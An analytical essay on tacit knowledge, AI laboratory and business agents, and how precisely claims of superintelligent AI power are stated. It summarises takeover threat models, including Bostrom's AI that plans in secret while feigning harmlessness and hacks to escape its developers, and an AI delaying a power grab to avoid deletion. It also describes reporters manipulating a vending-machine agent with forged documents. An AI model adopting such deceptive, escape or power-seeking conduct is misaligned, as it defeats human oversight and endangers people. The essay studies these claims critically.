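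This was partly because scientists held things back. Some answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and the visitor didn't know what else to ask. The builders also didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory gave others the impression that a certain part had to be made very precisely, which a British team found impossible. Meanwhile, two other teams had built working lasers, a British one by filing the part roughly into shape and an American one by using lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimated that the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by talking to each other.

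Most of this knowledge was relational, in his later terms, because people could write it down once they had noticed it. A later article was detailed enough to list part numbers, but researchers at one American laboratory who set out to follow it still began by telephoning its authors.

*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes a similar case about a much larger technology. Its evidence includes how long countries took to copy a design they already had on paper. In 1945 a spy gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave them top priority, but they took four years to build one, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, also by MacKenzie and Spinardi, recounts that Britain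 took longer than the original project too, although several British scientists had worked on it. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if the existing designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in a sense be "uninvented", and anyone who wanted them would have to reinvent much of the technology.

The Soviet case does not isolate the effect of missing know-how, because the country also had to build a new industry after a ruinous war. Dennis gives a closer comparison. In 1952 the United States opened a second weapons laboratory, whose staff could read everything the first had written down, and its first two tests failed. But the new laboratory had chosen to try unfamiliar designs, which would have raised the risk of failure anyway. Dennis concludes that a programme without tacit knowledge costs more, takes longer and fails more often at first, but usually does not stop.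 The laser study fits this conclusion too.

Tacit knowledge can also be built into equipment. Dennis describes how PCR, a method of copying DNA, at first worked only for a technician with "golden hands", and each laboratory had perhaps one. Now laboratories buy a machine that does it, without having to learn the technician's skill. Some tacit knowledge therefore eventually becomes available to anyone with money.

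### Learning from skilled workers' examples

A programmer writing conventional software has to spell out each step, which is impossible if nobody can say what the steps are. Machine learning avoids this problem by inferring the pattern from examples. A model trained on thousands of tactful refusals can write one, even though no programmer has defined tact.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom got an AI assistant that suggested replies during their chats. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Beginners and weaker agents gained most, while the best agents became slightly faster but gave slightly worse service. In an earlier version of the study (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months'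 experience without it. Weaker agents also began to write more like strong ones. During software outages, agents who had used the assistant still did better than before they had it, particularly if they had followed its suggestions closely, so they had probably learned from it.

The assistant seems to have passed on habits that the best agents might not have been able to describe. It could do this because the agents worked by typing, which left a complete record, and the firm could tell which chats had gone well. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which few agents had seen but for which the system still had enough examples.

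At the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, the benefit was more superficial. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, gave a similar assistant to randomly chosen agents, who became faster and got better ratings from customers. But customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem within three days. Alibaba already had fairly standard procedures for these problems, which may have left the assistant little to improve except the conversation. The best agents got worse on both ratings and repeat contacts. Ni and colleagues think the tool disrupted the way these agents handled several chats at once. They do not blame blind trust in AI, because these agents used the suggestions less than others did.

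### A trial with 153 novices

Laboratory work leaves less of a written record than customer support and depends more on manual skill and observation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with it. The study gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work on five tasks that together model a virology procedure. They received goals and equipment but no instructions. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off.

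Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the chance of success by about three-quarters or making it more than two and a half times as high.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through each procedure, even if they didn't finish it.

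Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests they needed to see somebody do the work. But a lack of tacit knowledge does not explain everything that went wrong. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on practised manual skill and visual judgment, yet 55% of people managed it without AI and 69% with it. Far fewer managed a task that required choosing the right genetic sequences and materials, and the models often gave wrong answers about it. Those were errors of explicit knowledge, and better models may not make them. The trial tested the models of mid-2025, so it cannot show how much the models of late 2026 would help.

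### Laboratories that AI directs

An AI system that controls robots does not have to explain anything to a beginner. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory to find a cheaper recipe for making proteins outside living cells. The model designed a batch of experiments, the robots ran them and sent back the measurements, and the model designed the next batch. R&D World reports that the lab ran 36,000 experiments in six months, about 200 a day. The best recipe cost 40% less per gram of protein than the previous record, according to *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

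OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* notes that protein synthesis recipes are hard to improve by intuition because many ingredients interact. The laboratory replaced an expert's feel for the mixture with very many attempts, which works when each attempt is cheap and a machine can measure the result. People had designed and built the equipment that supplied the physical skill, so Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, credits both them and the model.

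*AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) describes a similar system that Google has tested. Its software keeps an up-to-date digital copy of the workbench, including the position of the robot arm and the amount of liquid in each well, and checks each instruction for collisions and other mistakes before the robot carries it out. In one experiment the AI agent identified what looked like a better molecule, but a comparison with controls showed it did not recognise its target. The agent changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Google calls the system a research prototype, and scientists still check its plans and watch the robots.

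Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) reports that a robot scientist in Sweden proposes its own questions about yeast and helps test them. The title of Sisson (2026), *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, suggests that people remain useful when the machinery breaks down. AI has therefore removed part of the bottleneck in laboratories with standard equipment and quick measurements, but it has done less for work that nobody has automated yet.

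### Ways to acquire the missing knowledge

An AI system can acquire tacit or local knowledge in several ways. The times in the table are rough judgements.

| Route | What it suits | Time needed | Access needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recordings | Habits that leave a trace, such as chats or filmed operations | Days or weeks of training, but years of collecting if the events are rare | The records, and some sign of which attempts went well |
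| Sensors | Present facts, such as stock or temperature | Seconds, once somebody has installed them | Permission to put them where the facts are |
| Robots | Skills of hand and eye | Months or years, less with standard equipment | Machines, space and people to repair them |
| Trial and error | Know-how that nobody has yet | As long as the results take, multiplied by the number of rounds | Freedom to fail many times |
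| Asking people | Facts and habits that people can describe | Minutes to days | People who are willing, honest and aware of what matters |

Trial and error can produce know-how that no human has, but it works much better for goals that allow many attempts. A system can fail thousands of times at making a protein and keep trying, while someone who tries to overthrow a government usually gets one attempt.

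An AI system can question thousands of people at once without tiring. But the laser builders could not have told it that banister rail would do, because they did not know it themselves. People may also have reasons to keep quiet. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that firms generally do not pay their best workers for the examples that AI systems learn from. A worker who expects an AI system to take her job has as much reason to hide her methods from it as a laser builder had to hide his from a rival.

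Once a model has learned a skill, however, the model's owner no longer depends on the people who taught it. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as something people can store, copy and transfer "by impersonal means". A model's weights let people copy some tacit knowledge in the same way, even though nobody has put it into words. If the last masters of a craft had trained a model before they died, their successors might not have to reinvent the craft.

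### Agents in shops and offices

When Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office in 2025, the model charged $3 for a can of Coke Zero that employees could take free from a fridge nearby. Claude kept the same price even after a customer told it about the fridge, so it failed to act on local knowledge that it had.

A later version of the shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic had given it a newer model and better tools for tracking costs and stock, and made the model check prices and delivery times before answering customers. Much of the missing knowledge was therefore easy to supply once someone noticed what the model needed.

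False information was harder to deal with. In late 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* let a similar system run a vending machine in its newsroom. Reporters talked it into giving away its stock, partly by showing it forged board documents, and the business ended up more than $1,000 in the red. An employee who had worked in that newsroom for a year would probably have known which reporters to distrust.

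Simulated businesses, in which later models have made good profits, test local knowledge less well because everything the model needs to know reaches it as text. Epoch's trial with its own office work was more realistic in this respect, and the models did worse than its employees. But each model was like an employee on the first day of a job. New employees also make mistakes in their first week, before they learn whom to ask. The trial does not show how well a model would do after six months in the same office with a record of everything that happened there.

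### Whether many copies answer Hayek

In an essay published posthumously in 1967, the Polish economist Oskar Lange argued that a computer could solve a planner's equations in less than a second. This did not answer Hayek, who had already granted that the logical problem could be solved and had asked where the planner would get the facts.

A system with many copies on the spot is a better answer. Suppose a company has 100,000 shops, each with 1,000 important facts that change every day. An official reading one fact per second would need more than three years to read a single day's facts. A copy in each shop, reading at the same speed, could read that shop's facts in 17 minutes. It could also report the state of a particular lorry's clutch instead of a total for the region. Hayek's point about statistics therefore depended largely on how little a central office could read.

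The copies would still need to coordinate their decisions. If every shop sent all its facts to every other shop, each copy would have as much to read as the official. They would do better to send one another short summaries of what is scarce, which is what prices are. A company that worked like this would be following Hayek's advice to decentralise, but under a single owner. It might even decentralise better than a human firm, whose head office has to worry that branch managers will put their own interests first.

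Other parts of Hayek's argument do not depend on the planner's capacity. A copy of an AI system in a shop can count the tins on the shelf, but it cannot see that a regular customer is about to move away. Hayek wrote that others can use what a person knows only if that person makes the decision or actively cooperates in it. Some facts do not exist until people have to choose. For example, many people could not say what they would pay for a concert ticket until someone offers them one. In a 1968 lecture, Hayek described competition as a procedure for discovering such facts. An AI system could also discover them by trying different prices, but it would need real customers and time.

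These limits are most serious when a system is trying to gain power over people who oppose it, because those people have good reason to lie or hide what they know. A government could get some of the facts without their cooperation through surveillance. East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 staff and even more informers to do this in a country of 16 million. AI could do most of the listening and reading for far less money. But people talk less freely when they know the police are listening, so more surveillance does not always produce more facts.

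## Claims of AI power that do not say over whom or over what

An AI system that reads a whole country's messages could help the police find a dissident and still be unable to change her mind. Someone who says only that a superintelligence "would be powerful" has not said which of these it could do. A precise claim needs a domain (over whom) and a scope (over what), along with the chance of success, the means and the costs. It also needs a time frame, since people have more chances to interrupt a slow attempt.

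### What five well-known claims specify

Nick Bostrom describes how each of six superpowers would help an AI system take control of the world. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to his chapter on them, hacking would let the system steal hardware and money or escape its developers, social manipulation would win it support, and technology research would give it weapons and surveillance. In his scenario, the system first becomes good at improving itself, then plans in secret while pretending to be harmless, and finally acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people so that they cannot resist.

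But Bostrom counts a skill as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization. By definition, a system with the social manipulation superpower could out-manipulate everyone else, and the open question is whether any system will ever have it. An outline of his argument, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, states the premise he needs, that the system has the means to bring any resources on earth, including humans, under its control. This specifies a scope and a domain, but sets both to the maximum. Evidence that a system can break into computers would support only a small part of this premise.

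Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, claim that everybody dies if someone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" (quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*). They are less definite about what happens between the building and the deaths. The power that matters most here, in Dahl's sense, is over the people who could have stopped the system, such as the engineers who run its data centre. The book follows a fictional system called Sable step by step, but only as one way that events might go.

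In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky defines defeat as AI systems killing, enslaving or forcibly containing everyone, rather than merely misleading people. He argues that hundreds of millions of AI copies could acquire money and computers and recruit human allies.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, bases most of its case on adoption by particular users, namely AI companies, governments and armed forces. It expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. Readers can check whether these users adopt AI, but using AI is not the same as obeying it. The essay cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week. An official who asks a model to correct her grammar is not under its power, though one who copies a tariff rate from its answer is closer to it. The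 group suspects that this copying happened in the White House in 2025, which the government denies.

Dario Amodei has been the most specific about what AI would have power over. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that he has said people will want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, that AI systems may lead research teams, and that democracies may eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deploy them first. He also expects that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

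| Claim | Over whom | Over what | Likelihood | Means | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom | Everyone | Everything | A plausible default outcome | Six superpowers | Phases in order, no dates |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone | Survival | Near certain | Left open, with one example | No date |
| Karnofsky | Everyone | Life and liberty | Possible, no figure | Very many copies | No date |
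| AI Futures Project | AI companies, officials, armed forces | Research, regulation, defence | Likely | Adoption by users | Self-improvement in 2–10 years |
| Amodei | Depends on the task | Safety-critical decisions, research, perhaps weapons | No figure | People grant authority | Gradual |

What a system could lose by seeking power gets the least attention in these claims. If a system tried to seize power and failed, its developer would probably delete or retrain it. A system that cared about its goals might therefore wait for better odds or settle for less. In that case, a forecast of what it could do would be a poor guide to what it would try.

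### When power follows from the definition

Many AI researchers define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned this into a formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Let V(μ) be how well an agent does in an environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, and K(μ) the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The agent's intelligence is the sum, over all environments that a computer could simulate, of

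2^(−K(μ)) × V(μ).

This measure gives simple environments much more weight than complicated ones. An environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−1,000), so an agent could always fail in it and still have a nearly perfect score. If that environment were the politics of a particular country, such an agent would be superintelligent by this measure but have no power in that country.

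People who use the definition informally tend to drop the average and keep the phrase "ability to achieve goals". Intelligence then implies power by definition, because gaining power is a goal or a step towards one. If a system tries to win an election and loses, they can say that a more intelligent one would have won. Baldwin objected to the same excuse when analysts blamed a strong country's defeat on unskilled leaders.

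In *Social Function of Intellect*, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (1976) asked what use monkeys have for their intelligence. He remarked that a broad enough definition makes intelligence "self-evidently functional". Anyone who accepts such a definition has little reason to ask what monkeys do with their intelligence.

In May 2026, Patel described running into this problem in a conversation. He had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in many kinds of activity, and the other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that, by that definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He traces real power to authority and trust, so he thinks that games such as Go and Diplomacy give the wrong impression by rewarding strategic reasoning. Diplomacy is an odd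 example because its players need their rivals' trust, although no player holds an office that the others must obey.

One can defend the definition against Patel's example by comparing people who start with the same resources. Trump inherited money, and Xi rose through a party that his father had helped to lead. Stalin is a harder case because he was a cobbler's son. But thousands of other revolutionaries also started with little, so luck must partly explain why he, rather than one of them, came to rule the Soviet Union. A fair test would require repeating the contest many times, which is impossible.

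Barack and Jaegle (2022) argue in *Extended Intelligence* that intelligence, the disposition to perform tasks successfully, is a property of an agent together with its context, including its tools and other agents. Changing the context will generally change the performance. By their account, it makes little sense to ask how powerful a model's intelligence is without saying what the model is connected to.

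The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would rather drop the word "intelligence" from the discussion. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they say the important thing is power, "the ability to modify one's environment". Like David Chapman, they attribute humanity's growing power to knowledge and technology rather than better brains.

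Their definition also has a gap, because it leaves out other people. A farmer who drains a marsh has modified his environment without getting anyone to do anything. But separating capability from power lets them point out two places to intervene. People who fear superintelligence mostly expect very capable systems to become powerful, so they concentrate on giving them good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would try to stop capable systems from becoming powerful, for example by giving each one access only to what its task requires. This could work only if capability does not turn into power by itself.

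The AI Futures Project replies that intelligence is a meaningful concept when the differences are large. Nobody can say whether Mozart was more intelligent than Einstein, but he was certainly more intelligent than a tree shrew. That is true, but a large difference in intelligence does not settle who has power over whom, since, as Katja Grace observed, elephants do not rule gnats.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

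When asked exactly how a superintelligence would win, Yudkowsky famously answers that people can predict that a much stronger chess engine will beat them, even though they can't predict its moves. He and Soares expect a superintelligence to crush humanity just as easily. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) presents losing control of superhuman AI as the one "easy call" in their argument, even though the future is otherwise hard to imagine.

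This is a good reply to someone who insists on knowing the means, since it would be unreasonable to dismiss a danger only because nobody can describe it move by move. But it does not help with scope, because the rules of chess fix the scope in advance. A player wins by checkmating the opponent, both sides start with the same pieces, and the engine's opponent cannot unplug it.

The prediction also depends on a record of thousands of rated games played by engines and people, which shows how often a player of one strength beats a player of another. No such record exists for contests between AI systems and governments. A chess rating also applies only to chess played from the normal starting position. It doesn't measure skill at poker, and even the best engines lose some games when they start with a handicap.

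Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* also calls chess a poor model. It suggests that battles and elections may be too complex for anyone to understand and control perfectly, however clever they are. A reply to the essay *Superintelligence is not omniscience* answers a similar objection by saying that a good planner would choose plans that don't rely on predicting the unpredictable. A general who cannot forecast the weather can choose an attack that works in sun or rain. Such plans are easier to find for some goals than for others. A hacker who wants to copy a file may not need to predict public opinion, but every plan for winning an honest election depends on how voters react.

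### Many routes to power

Another common reply is that a superintelligence would have many routes to power and would need only one of them to work. If it had n independent routes, each with a probability p of success, its chance of succeeding by at least one would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If ten independent routes each have a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is about 65%. Showing that any one route is unlikely to work is therefore a weak objection.

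The routes are rarely independent, though. Stealing money, recruiting helpers and building weapons would all require the system to keep running without its developer noticing what it was doing. If it has a 20% chance of managing that, and the 10% figures apply only if it does, the total chance of success falls to 13%. A failed attempt may also put defenders on guard against the next one. But a system that could fail without anyone noticing might get many more than ten attempts. How much the number of routes matters therefore depends on what they have in common, and finding that out requires saying what each route is and whom it would have to work on.

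### Whether people will hand over authority

An AI system would not need to seize power if people gave it some. AI leaders argued publicly about this in November 2026. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. People who hold this view argue by analogy that once self-driving cars are demonstrably safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Sam Altman also defended human agency.

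Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). According to *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he opposes letting AI govern but thinks that letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug is clearly desirable in many cases. He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products.

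Delegation is the most convincing reply because intelligence doesn't have to be turned into money or force first. If a hospital tells its nurses to follow a model's advice on doses, the model affects what they do from the first day. The hospital supplies the authority, which answers Patel's objection that power depends on it.

But authority normally has a limited scope. The nurses who follow the model on doses would not follow it on how to vote, and the hospital can withdraw the instruction. How easily it can do so depends on what it would lose by withdrawing it, which is Baldwin's test of dependence. A hospital that has kept its pharmacists can switch the model off right away, but one that dismissed them years ago may have to keep following the model's advice even if it no longer trusts it. Many narrow grants of authority could each be sensible and still add up to a dependence that nobody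 chose.

Amodei's distinction between tasks and government is therefore useful but harder to maintain than it sounds. Driving a car is a task that affects the passengers and whoever is on the road. Deciding who gets a loan, a hospital bed or a prison sentence is also a task, but a system that made all three decisions would do much of what a government does. Autonomous weapons are a special case, because a weapon deployed against a foreign army would also work against the people who deployed it.

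### Whether caution justifies assuming the worst

Some people accept that the evidence is thin but think it prudent to assume that intelligence converts into every kind of power, because wrongly assuming that it doesn't could be fatal. Baldwin considered a similar argument about military planning. He agreed that saving money for a disaster is prudent, because the same savings will pay for a small misfortune or a large one. Other preparations are less flexible. A country that stores food for a seven-year famine may find it harder to refuse poor countries' requests for food aid, and one that prepares to live without imports weakens its position in trade talks. Preparing for the worst can leave a country less able to deal with something milder and more likely.

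The same can happen with AI. If a government put all advanced AI research into one guarded laboratory, it might lower the risk that a system escapes, but it would give whoever ran the laboratory an opportunity to seize power. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

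The AI Futures Project objects that people who are very uncertain should not act as if they knew they were safe. Its example is early March 2020, when some commentators thought a global pandemic unlikely because it required unproven assumptions. Governments that waited for proof lost time. Baldwin also faulted military planners for considering what an enemy could do but ignoring what it wanted. That criticism does not apply to the AI Futures Project, whose main concern is that AI systems should not want to harm people.

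Baldwin's examples also involve losses from which a country can recover, unlike extinction. If the guarded laboratory lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point and raised the chance of a dictatorship by two, many people would accept the trade, but they would need some estimate of both effects to make that choice. Caution is a reason to prepare for unlikely events, but it isn't evidence that they are likely. A planner who assumes that AI will have power over everyone and everything still has to decide whether to protect laboratories, banks or elections first.

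### A claim that evidence could count against

Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially those working in teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think that chance limits how well anyone can do either and that people are already close to the limit. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level, because the best human forecasters have improved a good deal since the 1980s.

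The prediction about persuasion shows why scope matters. In one set of tests, people talked with an AI model, and researchers then asked whether they believed a claim or gave them the chance to donate a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that people often give to charity anyway. A model that gets people to donate £20 may be unable to talk anyone into something dangerous.

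The claim that a superintelligence could manipulate people is vague. A more specific version might be that a particular AI system, using only email and telephone calls, can get an employee to reveal an administrator's password at half of all medium-sized companies, within 30 days and for less than $10,000 per company. The domain is the companies' employees, and the scope is revealing a password. Almost no employee would reveal one unasked, so Dahl's measure of the system's power, M, would be about 0.5.

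Companies already hire security firms to test their staff in this way, so researchers could compare the system with human attackers. Suppose they tried the system, with permission, on 40 companies chosen at random. If the claim were true, the system would have about one chance in 900 of succeeding at ten or fewer, so a result that low would be strong evidence against the claim.

Even success at all 40 would be evidence only about passwords. To learn whether the skill is versatile, the researchers would have to test the same system, without further training, on a bank's loan officers and on striking union members. Tricking a loan officer once may be enough to lose the bank some money, but the union members would have to stay persuaded and return to work every morning, even with time to talk it over and change their minds.
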